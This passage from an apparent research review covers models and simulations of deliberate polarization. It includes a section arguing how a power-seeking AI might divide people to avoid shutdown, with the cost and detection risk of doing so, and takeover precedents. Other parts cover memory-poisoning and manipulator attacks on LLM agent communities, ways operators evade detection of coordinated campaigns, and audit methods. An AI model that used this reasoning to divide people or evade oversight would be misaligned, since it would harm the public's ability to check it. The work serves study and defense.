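| Push the two pairs apart | 0.71 and −0.71 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| Split each pair of friends | 0.31 and −0.31 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Widening the gap between the pairs produces about five times as much polarization as splitting up the friends. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that the operators of Uncle Spam appeared to be exploiting existing divisions.

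The last column covers a version in which the opinions people express at the end of one round, such as an election campaign, become their inner opinions in the next. An adversary who counted only one round of disagreement would do slightly better by setting friends against each other. But friends' opinions converge again over time, so an adversary planning for many rounds should push the two pairs apart. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that this kind of split, along the network's weakest connections, is always best when the rounds are endless.

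Gaitonde and colleagues also considered people who form their opinions online but meet others offline. Suppose two groups of 100 people have hardly any online ties between them, but each person knows everyone in the other group in person. The adversary can then produce disagreement of about 200R², compared with at most R²/4 when both networks are the same. This is because the online contacts who might moderate people's opinions are almost all in their own group, while the people they argue with in person are in the other. Separate networks do not always help the adversary, but the researchers regard the exceptions as unusual.

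These results show how an agent could divide people efficiently, but they don't explain why it would, because the researchers made division the goal. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also leaves out much of what matters in politics. People's opinions in it move toward those of their contacts and never away from them, and two people who hate each other but share the same opinion count as fully united. Some later researchers have used language models instead of equations to simulate each person.

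### A ruler who may need to reverse policy

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group, or "elite," for which division is a means to another end. The elite must repeatedly choose between two policies, and the one it wants each time depends on circumstances. It can adopt a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. It can pay to change public support, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

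Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split. He proves that a single elite either leaves support for a policy unchanged or moves it toward 50 percent. The elite benefits from a public near 50 percent because it will need to persuade only a few people if it has to switch policies.

Suppose 90 percent of the public supports the policy that the elite wants now, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy next time. Getting its way is worth 1, and changing support by a fraction x costs kx². The table shows the elite's expected gain next time minus everything it spends on persuasion.

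| What the elite does now | Expensive persuasion (k = 10) | Cheap persuasion (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves support at 90 percent | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lowers support to 77 percent | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Kunievsky proved that cheaper persuasion makes a single elite move the public toward an even split faster. In his model, an elite with a large majority does best to leave it alone when persuasion is expensive, but if the cost halves, it does better to pay to turn some of its own supporters against a policy it currently wants. He expects AI to lower the cost by producing, testing and personalizing messages on a large scale.

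AI might also weaken this incentive by improving forecasts. An elite that is confident it will keep wanting the current policy has less need for insurance. But if the elite expects the current, unusual situation to end soon, better forecasts give it more reason to move opinion toward the middle in advance.

The elite in this model values division only as a means to an end, and would stop paying for it if it knew its own views would never change. People choose this strategy, and AI only makes it cheaper.

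### Rivals who prefer a united public

An evenly split public is also easy for an opponent to win over. Kunievsky therefore added a second elite that takes turns in power with the first and always wants the opposite policy. In this version, the elite in power may prefer a majority so large that its rival wouldn't find it worthwhile to overturn it, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock."

Suppose persuasion is costly (k = 10), 75 percent of the public supports the policy that the first elite wants, and the rival governs next. Overturning that majority would cost the rival 0.63, less than the 1 it would gain, so the first elite's expected benefit from the next period is zero. If the first elite raises support to 82 percent, overturning the majority would cost the rival as much as the rival would gain, and the policy stays in place. There is an even chance that the first elite will still want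 the policy, so raising support brings it an expected benefit of 0.5 at a cost of 0.04.

As persuasion gets cheaper, the semi-lock at first requires an even larger majority, reaching 95 percent at k = 5. Below k = 4, the rival could profitably overturn even unanimous support. Kunievsky's computer solutions for many turns fit this pattern. When persuasion is expensive, both elites often leave a united public alone. When it is very cheap, they move the public toward an even split, because neither can stop the other from winning it back.

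Kunievsky's results apply only partly to polarization as most people understand it, because his measure depends on how evenly people split and not on how far apart they are. Five people at −0.2 and five at 0.2 would count as fully polarized, and moving them to −0.8 and 0.8 would not change the score. An elite could keep the public near an even split without making anyone more extreme or more hostile, and many close elections probably look like that. Kunievsky also leaves out harms such as political violence, which might deter a ruler who has to live with the consequences. He identifies an incentive but presents no evidence that any government has acted on it.

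### Moderates who fall silent

A public can also look divided when nobody's opinion has changed. *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, a 2026 paper by Sarkar and Hadfield, models people with fixed opinions between 0 and 1 who choose whether to speak online and how heated their language will be. People with stronger opinions get more out of speaking. Heated language from the other side makes speaking less rewarding, and heated language from one's own side makes it less necessary. Moderates have the least to gain, so they go quiet first, and the people still posting are more extreme than the population as a whole.

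Sarkar and Hadfield then add media outlets and advocacy groups that influence what people believe about each other. An ideological organization wants expressed opinion to move toward its own side, so it benefits when moderates on that side stay silent. Its best strategy is usually to exaggerate how extreme people are, especially opponents. If opponents average 0.4, it should portray them as averaging about 0.2. A participatory organization wants as many people as possible to speak, so it should portray the same opponents as averaging close to 0.5, because people are more willing to join a discussion they expect to be mild.

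In a simulation with 100 users, a recommender learned which kind of organization to show each person and earned a reward whenever that person spoke up. The true average opinion was 0.6 among users who approved of a proposal and 0.4 among those who disapproved. The table covers only the approvers.

| Approvers who | Their own average opinion | What they believe about disapprovers | What they believe about other approvers |
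|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke in a participatory community | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Spoke in an ideological community | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Stayed silent | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

The silent users were the most moderate and had the most exaggerated beliefs about both sides. The recommender was rewarded for participation, and as a by-product it increased the apparent division by sorting people into separate communities. It did not generally favor hostile material. It earned the same reward when a moderate joined a calm discussion as when a partisan joined a heated one.

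The simulation also suggests that a common remedy, raising the penalty for heated language across a platform, could backfire because moderates, who gain little from speaking, may go quiet first. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest showing more material from participatory organizations to people with extreme opinions, since they would speak up either way.

The model shows why posts alone are weak evidence about opinions. By design, it can't show whether apparent division eventually becomes real. That could happen if people who overestimate their opponents' extremism come to dislike them more.

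### The argument that a power-seeking AI would divide people

An AI system is power-seeking if it tries to gain influence or resources, or to avoid being shut down, because this would help it reach its other goals. The argument that such a system would divide people runs as follows:

1. People could stop or restrict the system if they acted together.
2. Divided people find it harder to act together.
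3. The system can divide people at an acceptable cost and risk.
4. It therefore gains from dividing them, whichever side each person ends up on.

Gaitonde and colleagues cite Twitter's 2019 disclosure of a coordinated effort to sow discord in Hong Kong, which aimed to make protesters less effective at organizing. The disclosure is evidence that people have tried to gain from division, but not that they succeeded.

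Two works come close to making the argument about AI, but both describe humans exploiting division. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, asks whether the European conquests of the early sixteenth century show how an AI system could take over from a weak starting position. The Portuguese commander Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, yet he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso, like Cortés and Pizarro, exploited local conflicts to gain allies, who were crucial to his success. He cautions that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

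These conflicts existed before the conquerors arrived. The conquerors also needed one side to join them, which is different from making two sides hate each other. Disease killed a large part of the population in Mexico and Peru, so it is hard to say how much the alliances alone achieved. The cases suggest that an AI system might look for existing factions to ally with, but they are weaker evidence that it would try to polarize a whole population.

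Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give a mathematical version. They are concerned with people who lose their livelihoods, and eventually their political power, to AI. On one side is a movement to restrict AI, split into m parts. On the other is a movement to replace people with AI, which is split into n parts and has s times the total strength. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, until one side has lost them all. In the simplest version, the first side wins with probability

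q = (1 − rᵐ) / (1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ), where r = sm/n

If r is 1, the probability is m/(m + n). Park and Tegmark proved that when the opponent is strong enough, people have the best chance if they are completely united. The next table applies their formula to an undivided opponent, which could be an AI system.

| Number of parts people are split into | Chance of winning if the opponent is a quarter as strong | Chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong |
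|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 4 | 80% | 12% |

Even in a model built to explain divide-and-conquer tactics, division helps only an agent that is already powerful. A strong AI system would gain a lot by splitting people into four groups. A weak one would gain nothing from a four-way split, and it would hurt itself by splitting them into two, because it would have to defeat two groups, each still stronger than itself.

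People in this model must give something up to unite, so they do it only if it improves their chance of winning enough. If four groups know that the opponent is twice as strong as they are, uniting raises their chance from 12 to 33 percent. If they believe it is a quarter as strong, their chance appears to be 80 percent whether or not they unite. An AI opponent could therefore keep people apart by making them underestimate it, without making them angry at each other.

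Park and Tegmark's own examples mostly involve this kind of reassurance. They argue that people with a stake in AI play down its future dangers, which discourages those who have not yet lost work from supporting those who have. In 2022, for instance, some digital artists thought warnings about AI image generators were overblown and decided to wait and see. Within a year, the generators had improved greatly and many artists had lost income. The artists were disunited, but they had not become politically polarized or come to hate each other.

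### When an AI system would prefer agreement or calm

The second step of the argument, that divided people find it harder to act together, depends on what divides them. Voters who despise each other over immigration might still agree to shut down a dangerous AI system, and a shared threat could bring them closer. The division that would protect the system is disagreement about the system itself, or distrust between the governments, companies and regulators that would have to cooperate. An AI system that made the general public more hostile to each other might create a lot of conflict without making itself any safer.

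The third step depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose people are split into two groups and the AI system is twice as strong as they are. If it secretly splits them into four, their chance of winning falls from 24 to 12 percent. If they catch it and unite, their chance rises to 33 percent. Under these assumptions, the attempt helps the system only if the chance of getting caught is below about 54 percent. A system that expected to win eventually without interfering might avoid even a much smaller risk, particularly if getting caught would also show people how dangerous it was.

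Some goals would favor agreement from the start. An AI system that wanted the public to trust it would try to move everyone in the same direction. In Gaitonde and colleagues' model, that is also the best plan for an agent that wants to move opinions as far as possible from where they began, and it works equally well on any network. A system that already had legal rights or permission to operate would be in a similar position to Kunievsky's elite with a rival. It would want a majority too large for its opponents to overturn, because an evenly divided public would put its legal status at risk at every election.

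An AI system may also depend on the society it is trying to influence. As long as people run the power stations, chip factories and data centers it needs, serious unrest could harm the system as much as it harms them. The system would lose that reason to prefer calm if it no longer needed people's work.

The same system could benefit from calm at one time and division at another. While people underestimate it, they have little reason to unite against it, and stirring up conflict might draw attention to it. Once they recognize its strength and have reason to unite, the system gains by dividing them. But by then they would also be more likely to suspect it of causing their quarrels.

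## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Equation-based models represent each person as a number, but researchers can also have language models play the people. Each one is given a profile and can read posts, write replies and choose its contacts. In some of these simulated societies, the agents separated into camps without anyone trying to divide them. In others, researchers added an attacker whose goal was to increase division, and a few agents or messages were enough to do it. None of these simulations shows an agent discovering that it can earn some other reward by causing division, and it is uncertain how much any of them reveals about people.

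### A small social network with no attacker

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple social network of 500 users, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile drawn from an American election survey, including age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

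The users mostly followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E-I index:

(ties between groups − ties within groups) / all ties

The index is −1 if everyone follows only their own group and 0 if half of all ties cross between groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92 percent of ties stayed within a group. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers (correlation 0.11). Llama and DeepSeek models produced the same general pattern.

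The index counts only who follows whom. It does not show that the camps were hostile or that anyone's opinions became more extreme, so the result is closer to sorting than to the other kinds of polarization.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time | Spread attention more evenly, but did not reduce one-sided following and gave partisan users a larger advantage |
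| Show less of what is already popular | Spread attention somewhat more evenly |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Show more posts that express empathy and reasoning | Raised the E-I index to −0.74 and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but concentrated attention on fewer posts |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the camps |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect on the camps |

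Even with the most successful remedy, about 87 percent of ties stayed within a group. One of the five runs without a remedy also ended at −0.74, so some of the remedy's improvement could be due to chance.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such camps can form without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic network did contain a simple one, which filled half of every feed with popular posts from strangers. The camps also formed in a version that sorted those posts by time, which is better evidence for their conclusion. They suggest that reposting is the cause, because people repost what they react to, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows along party lines.

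Other simulations suggest that a recommender can add to polarization. In *PolicySim* (2026), agents' opinions became more extreme over time, and more so when a recommender chose what they saw. The added polarization was a by-product of the recommender showing agents increasingly similar content.

Agents also seek out similar agents outside the laboratory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social network for language-model agents, covering 32,000 agents and 7 million posts and interactions. As on human networks, similar agents tended to connect and to influence each other, but toxic posting followed different patterns than it does among humans.

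### Agents that argue and choose their contacts

*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents whose opinions could change. Each agent started with one of five positions on an issue, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right, and had no other background. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its position and tried to persuade a contact or a stranger. Agents then updated their positions after reading the messages they had received, and they could also break off contact with other agents.

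At the start, 40 percent of the agents were neutral. That share fell to 22.5 percent in the simulation about party support, 5.1 percent in the one about banning abortion and 0.4 percent in the one about gun control. The rest joined a left-leaning or right-leaning camp. By the end, 48.5 to 88.3 percent of conversations, depending on the issue, were between agents in the same camp.

Piao and colleagues define polarization as the average distance from neutral, which is 0 if everyone is neutral and 2 if everyone is at an extreme. A population that agreed unanimously on a far-left position would therefore get the highest possible score. The presence of two camps is better evidence of division than the score.

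The left-leaning camp was larger at first because right-leaning agents, unlike left-leaning ones, sometimes switched sides even after talking to an agent that shared their view. The two camps became balanced when agents had to check their messages and new positions for consistency and rewrite them if necessary. This correction removed much of the model's bias, but it may have made the agents less likely to change their positions.

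When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' self-chosen network with a random or unchanging one, a single camp took over. Two camps apparently survived only if agents could choose their contacts and so avoid their opponents. Users in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation also chose whom to follow.

The researchers also tried five ways of reducing existing polarization. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered the score by 11.8 percent, and neutral messages from influential accounts lowered it by 8.8 percent. The other three methods, which changed whom agents talked to or heard from, had smaller effects. A platform can't make its human users open-minded by instructing them to be, though it can change their feeds.

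### Manipulators with fixed opinions

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, added manipulators to simulated networks to raise polarization. They used networks from Twitter and Reddit and one artificial network, and most of their agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The agents discussed topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Between two and six of them became manipulators, which took an extreme version of the opinion they already leaned toward and posted more often than before.

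The researchers compared each network with the same network without manipulators, averaging ten runs. They measured both the variance of opinions and the average distance from neutral, so they could tell a divided population from one that had moved to a single extreme. Both measures rose, and more manipulators produced a faster and larger rise. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs. The variance also includes the manipulators' own extreme opinions, which account for some of the increase.

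Manipulators did the most damage when they were spread across communities on both sides. This agrees with the mathematical result that an adversary gains most by pushing existing groups apart. Manipulators whose opinions could change had much less effect, and polarization in their networks often drifted back toward its normal level.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested two groups of defenses. In the first, some agents acted as moderators, either staying neutral or opposing whatever most of their neighbors believed. The contrarian moderators generally worked better against manipulators, but could increase polarization when there were no manipulators. The second group of defenses changed the whole network, for example by adding neutral posts, filtering extreme ones or creating ties between communities. Getting everyone to post more had a notable effect because it made the manipulators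 less dominant. The defenses generally lowered polarization, but not to its normal level.

### An attack that spreads through agents' memories

The attacker in *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also aims to increase polarization, but cannot change any agent's instructions. The targets are AI agents on a simulated version of MoltBook, a Reddit-like site for agents. The agents discuss questions such as what it means when an agent says it "wants" something.

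The attack gives a few agents arguments for opinions they already hold. These agents store the arguments in memory and later repeat them in public discussions, where other agents pick them up. Bu and colleagues targeted 10 percent of the agents in communities of 30 to 50 and, after five rounds, compared these communities with the same ones run without the attack. They repeated each condition 20 times.

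| Measure | Without the attack | With the attack | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | 0.098 | 0.146 | 1 |
| Esteban-Ray index | 0.130 | 0.213 | 0.5 |

The Esteban-Ray index, which is high when two camps are large, similar in size and far apart, rose by about 64 percent, and the variance rose by about 49 percent. Both increased in 44 of 48 combinations of question, language model and memory system. The communities were still far from completely divided. Most of the change came from agents that the attacker had never targeted.

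Targeting more agents did not reliably increase polarization. In one set of tests, the index was 0.059 with 5 percent of agents targeted, 0.081 with 10 percent and 0.056 with 20 percent. Bu and colleagues suggest that a larger attack can push too many agents into the same camp, which leaves the community less divided.

They also tested what happened when the other agents could not see anything the targeted agents wrote. In discussions of two questions, the Esteban-Ray index was almost the same as without the attack. The variance rose from 0.054 to 0.059 in one and from 0.124 to 0.155 in the other, so blocking their messages removed most, but perhaps not all, of the effect. To use this defense, a platform would need to know which agents the attacker had reached.

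### Rival campaigns that reduced division

Two campaigns arguing against each other do not necessarily divide their audience. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had one campaign agent argue for a claim and another argue against it. Each agent's goal was to win the argument, and neither had an incentive to cause division. Each could send 250 messages over 25 rounds to a population of 30 agents, which also read each other's opinions.

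The researchers tested eight claims, from the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to the well-supported one that vaccination has reduced child deaths. For comparison, they ran the same populations with no campaign or only one. The variance of opinions fell by 29 to 45 percent without a campaign, and fell further in every condition with a campaign, for all eight claims. When the population began as two communities with different opinions, the campaigns mainly brought the communities closer together. Nasim and Fay tested no separate defenses, but a campaign against a false claim plays a similar role.

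These results seem to conflict with those of Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues and of Bu and colleagues, probably because Nasim and Fay's campaigns sent messages to agents at random, whereas the attackers reinforced the opinions that particular agents or communities already held. Suppose two equal camps start at −0.4 and 0.4, and messages move each agent a quarter of the way toward the average position they express.

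| Who hears what | Positions afterward | Distance between camps | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears anything | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Everyone hears only the argument for 1 | −0.05 and 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Everyone hears both arguments, for −1 and 1 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Each camp hears only its own side | −0.55 and 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.30 |

An operator who posts on both sides could therefore reduce polarization if everyone sees all the posts and finds them persuasive. To increase it, the operator has to reach each side separately or provoke people into rejecting the other side. This example leaves out both tactics, which the Internet Research Agency used.

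The campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, did not always argue as instructed. The agent assigned to claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97 percent of its messages. The agent assigned to deny that vaccination has reduced child deaths argued that it has in 58 percent of its messages. On such claims, the two campaigns often argued the same side. But on the three contested claims, both agents mostly argued their assigned sides, and polarization still fell.

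### Assigned and discovered strategies

In all the simulations with an attacker, the researchers had decided in advance to increase polarization. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues chose the manipulators and fixed their opinions. The manipulators only wrote posts expressing those opinions, and their instructions didn't mention division. Bu and colleagues designed the attack themselves. Both studies show that a simulated society can be divided, but they don't show that an agent would choose to divide it.

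Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues mention earlier work in which Zareer and Selmic used reinforcement learning to find manipulation strategies. This work comes closer because the system had to learn how to divide people. But Zareer and Selmic trained it to maximize polarization, so it did not have to learn that division was useful for some other goal.

Larooij and Törnberg's users and Piao and colleagues' agents had no reward that division could increase. They formed camps as a by-product of choosing whom to follow, talk to or believe. Of the agents in this section, only Nasim and Fay's campaign agents are known to have departed from an assigned strategy, and they did so by arguing for what the evidence supports, which is unlikely to increase division.

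A simulation of the missing case would reward an agent for something like the replies it gets, let it choose which opinions to express, and run for enough rounds that it could learn from the results. Kasirzadeh and Evans did something similar with their recommender, but they modeled its users as simple formulas.

### Reasons to doubt the agents

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans behave, so a model told to act as a conservative from Texas may imitate a stereotype of one. A society of such agents would look more divided than the people it represents. Larooij and Törnberg, who assigned party affiliations to their simulated users, warn that the agents may carry social biases and describe their findings as a starting point.

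Other biases push agents toward agreement. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own opening opinions, but every agent hedged so much that its score was exactly zero, and the researchers had to assign starting attitudes to get any disagreement. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of problem mainly to the training that turns models into helpful assistants, which makes it hard to get them to act like realistic, varied people. Nasim and Fay also cite a comparison with human discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which groups of agents converged too much. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) describes earlier work in which agents tended to converge on scientifically correct views unless researchers gave them a confirmation bias.

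A simulation could therefore exaggerate division or hide it, depending on which tendency is stronger. This makes it hard to correct for the error.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect the results, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge. They told each agent how stubborn it was and that stubborn people change their opinions less, so their results partly reflect how well the model followed instructions. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that human-sounding posts are not evidence for a theory of human behavior and that even a default prompt is not a neutral baseline. In their own tests, though, agents' engagement responded systematically to how much information they saw and to what they were told others were doing.

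The broadest review is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies. It checks them against six requirements, including that the prompt should not determine the outcome and that the model should not be able to identify what the experiment is about. Among studies of polarization and echo chambers that gave enough information to judge, only 46.4 percent met the first of these two requirements, and the same share met the second. About 58 percent compared their results with real human data.

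Across all the studies, six recent models correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment from its instructions 65.2 percent of the time. A model that recognizes a polarization experiment might produce polarization because that is the expected result. A correct guess doesn't prove that this happened, but when the researchers reran five well-known kinds of simulation under stricter conditions, many of the reported effects disappeared or reversed.

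Some comparisons with people are more encouraging. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 agents and tested ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Adding news to the agents' feeds changed the outcome in the same direction as in a comparable human experiment, and by a similar amount once the researchers adjusted for how much news each group saw. The study did not measure polarization, though, and the way people come to hate their opponents may be harder to simulate than their clicks on news.

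In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, a time-ordered feed strengthened the advantage of partisan users, a result that fits less well with evidence from a real platform. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's time-ordered feed showed people less partisan and less hostile tweets than its engagement ranking did. The simulation measured who gained followers and reposts, while the Twitter study measured what people saw, so both findings could be correct. But a platform that relied on the simulation alone might reject a change that would make its feed less divisive.

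### People in an artificial network

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 people each spend ten minutes alone on a site resembling X, where 30 GPT-4o-mini agents had already been discussing universal basic income. In one version, the agents held extreme views and wrote in an emotional, confrontational style. In the other, they were moderate and admitted uncertainty.

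| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Polarized agents | Moderate agents |
|---|---|---|
| How polarized the discussion seemed | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| How emotional it seemed | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| How much uncertainty people expressed | 2.07 | 2.90 |

Participants clearly noticed the difference, so the agents' posts conveyed polarization convincingly. But the researchers had told the agents how to behave, and they did not compare the agents' posts with people's. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents without such instructions would divide the way people do.

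The experiment with human participants offers a rough check on how easily opinions move. In Piao and colleagues' simulation, the overall distribution of opinions changed in fewer than ten rounds of conversation. The human participants' opinions did not change significantly more in the polarized network than in the moderate one (p = 0.065), but participants spent only ten minutes on the site, and the artificial users posted nothing new during that time. Still, the result is consistent with the field experiments on real platforms, in which people's policy opinions usually changed little, and it suggests that simulated societies may polarize much faster than real ones.

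## How a strategy that favors no side could be detected

To establish that an AI system had learned to divide people, an investigator would need to find out who controls it, whether it drives people further apart, and whether it would stop if it no longer gained from doing so. No single test could answer all three questions. Researchers have gathered evidence from real platforms on the first two, but nobody appears to have published a test of the third on a deployed system.

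### Why checks for bias and false claims miss it

Platforms and researchers usually check content for false claims or for a lean toward one side, and a divisive feed could pass both checks. Suppose a recommender shows left-leaning users accurate reports of police violence and right-leaning users accurate reports of crimes by immigrants. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and an auditor who averaged over all users would find equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing material. If the two groups are the same size and the feed moves left-leaning users from −0.4 to −0.5 on an opinion scale and right-leaning users from 0.4 to 0.5, the average opinion stays at 0 while the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

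Users can become more divided even when each user's feed is balanced. Bu and colleagues designed an attack on simulated agents whose feeds each held about the same number of posts for every position. The attacker replaced one of a target's twelve posts with a more persuasive post for the same position, so a count of posts by position would have looked normal. But the variance of the agents' opinions ended up about 50% higher than without the attack.

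Typical tests for political bias in chatbots have a similar weakness, because they ask political questions without telling the chatbot anything about the person asking. A chatbot that agrees with whoever it is talking to could give moderate answers on such a test and still tell liberals and conservatives opposite things.

### Common control of opposing accounts

Accounts that argue with each other may belong to the same operator. To find such accounts, investigators look for ones that behave alike more often than chance would explain. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes a common method, which links two accounts if they do similar things within the same period and strengthens the link each time this happens. Operators can obscure these links by having their accounts do many irrelevant things, which also link them to unrelated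 users.

Operators can also use language models to hide. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested several detection methods on two-week samples of messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They added fake channels run by a language model, so they knew which channels belonged to a campaign. Each fake channel imitated a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover.

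| What the method looked for | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copied the same message | Each channel reworded the message |
| The same link within an hour | The campaign's posts shared a link | They had no shared link |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Channels posted within five minutes of each other | Channels spread their posts over six hours |
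| Similar meaning, even across languages | Each channel published four campaign posts a day | Each channel published one a day |

An operator can reword posts, spread them out and drop links with almost no effort. Comparing the meanings of posts is harder to evade, but even this method performed poorly on quiet campaigns. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

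Comparing meanings could also become less useful as more people write with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote everything, ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones, and every detection method failed.

Each of these campaigns pushed one message. In a two-sided operation, the same methods might find a group of accounts on each side without connecting the two groups. Shared infrastructure is better evidence of a connection. Anthropic traced the LKM network's roughly 70 news sites to one operator partly because the sites shared hosting and their addresses were registered within ten weeks of each other. Platforms can also compare logins, devices and payments, which outside researchers rarely see.

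Evidence of common control can prove that one operator ran both sides of an argument, but it doesn't establish a motive. The operator may have wanted a fight, an audience in both camps or cover for surveillance. The evidence also doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent chose the strategy. The operator's instructions can settle that, as they largely did in the Uncle Spam case.

### Comparing matched users

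An auditor can create test accounts that differ only in political leaning, then record what a recommender shows each one. The order of posts matters as much as the totals. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed left-wing and right-wing users mostly posts from the opposing side before switching to posts from their own. An auditor who added up everything both groups saw would find a balanced mix.

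Test accounts have no opinions to change, so measuring the effect on people requires a field experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two feeds. The auditor should then compare the spread of opinion in the two groups as well as the average.

Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1 and are roughly normally distributed, meaning that they follow a bell curve. One group gets the platform's usual feed and ends up with a variance of 0.30. The other gets a comparison feed and ends up with a variance of 0.25. Both groups have an average opinion of 0, so comparing averages reveals nothing. To compare the variances, the auditor can calculate

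z = ln(s₁² / s₂²) / √(2/(n₁ − 1) + 2/(n₂ − 1))

where s₁² and s₂² are the two variances, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the feeds had no effect on the spread, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

| Users in each group | z for the difference in averages | z for the difference in variances |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.3 |
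| 1,000 | 0 | 2.9 |

The auditor could detect the difference with 1,000 users in each group, but with only 200 it could easily be due to chance. If the usual feed raised the variance by only 2 percent, an auditor would need about 80,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most effects measured on real platforms have been small, so a null result from a few hundred volunteers is weak evidence that a feed does not divide people.

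The formula relies on opinions following a bell curve. Sample variances are more reliable than the formula implies if opinions form two tight camps, and less reliable if a few people hold very extreme opinions. An auditor can avoid relying on the bell curve by randomly reassigning users to the two groups many times and checking how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

Surveying the same people before and after the experiment can make the test more sensitive. The auditor would count any move away from the center as positive, whichever side the person is on. If the usual feed in the example increased everyone's distance from the center by the same proportion, the average user would move outward by 0.038. If people's answers otherwise vary between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.15, 200 users in each group would be enough (z of about 2.5). The comparison group is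 still necessary because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next.

The auditor should also measure hostility and sorting, which can increase even if the variance of opinions doesn't change. If the assignment was random and the groups differ clearly, the experiment shows that the feed moved people apart. But the system may have been matching posts to people's existing tastes and divided them only as a by-product.

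### Changing the reward

Ward and colleagues test whether Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money by asking whether he would still have done it if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. Developers can run a similar test on a recommender by retraining it so that dividing people no longer increases its reward. If the divisive behavior disappears, the recommender had probably learned it as a means to more reward. If the behavior remains, it is more likely a by-product. Of the kinds of evidence discussed here, only this test can distinguish a means from a by-product.

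One way to run the test is to set the discount factor to 0, so that the recommender counts only the next click. Another, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed as a safeguard, is to keep the long planning horizon but calculate later clicks as if the user had not changed.

The earlier break-even example shows how the incentive changes. In that example, three opposing posts turn a moderate user into a partisan who clicks more. The figures are for a session of 30 posts.

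| What the recommender is rewarded for | Clicks counted with the usual feed | Clicks counted if it polarizes the user first |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks in the session | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| The next click only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All clicks, calculated as if the user had not changed | 15.0 | 14.4 |

Polarizing the user is the better strategy only in the first row, so a recommender that had learned to polarize as a means of earning reward should stop under either of the other rewards. By contrast, the recommender that De Pasquale and colleagues describe shows people content on the side they already favor. It would do the same under all three rewards, so its users would still move apart.

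The short horizon is easier to set up, but the result is harder to interpret because it removes every reason to plan ahead, including harmless ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used the start of each session to identify the user's type, and a recommender might show opposing posts for that purpose alone. Calculating clicks as if the user had not changed targets the suspected motive more precisely, but it could give the wrong answer if developers poorly model how an unchanged user would have behaved.

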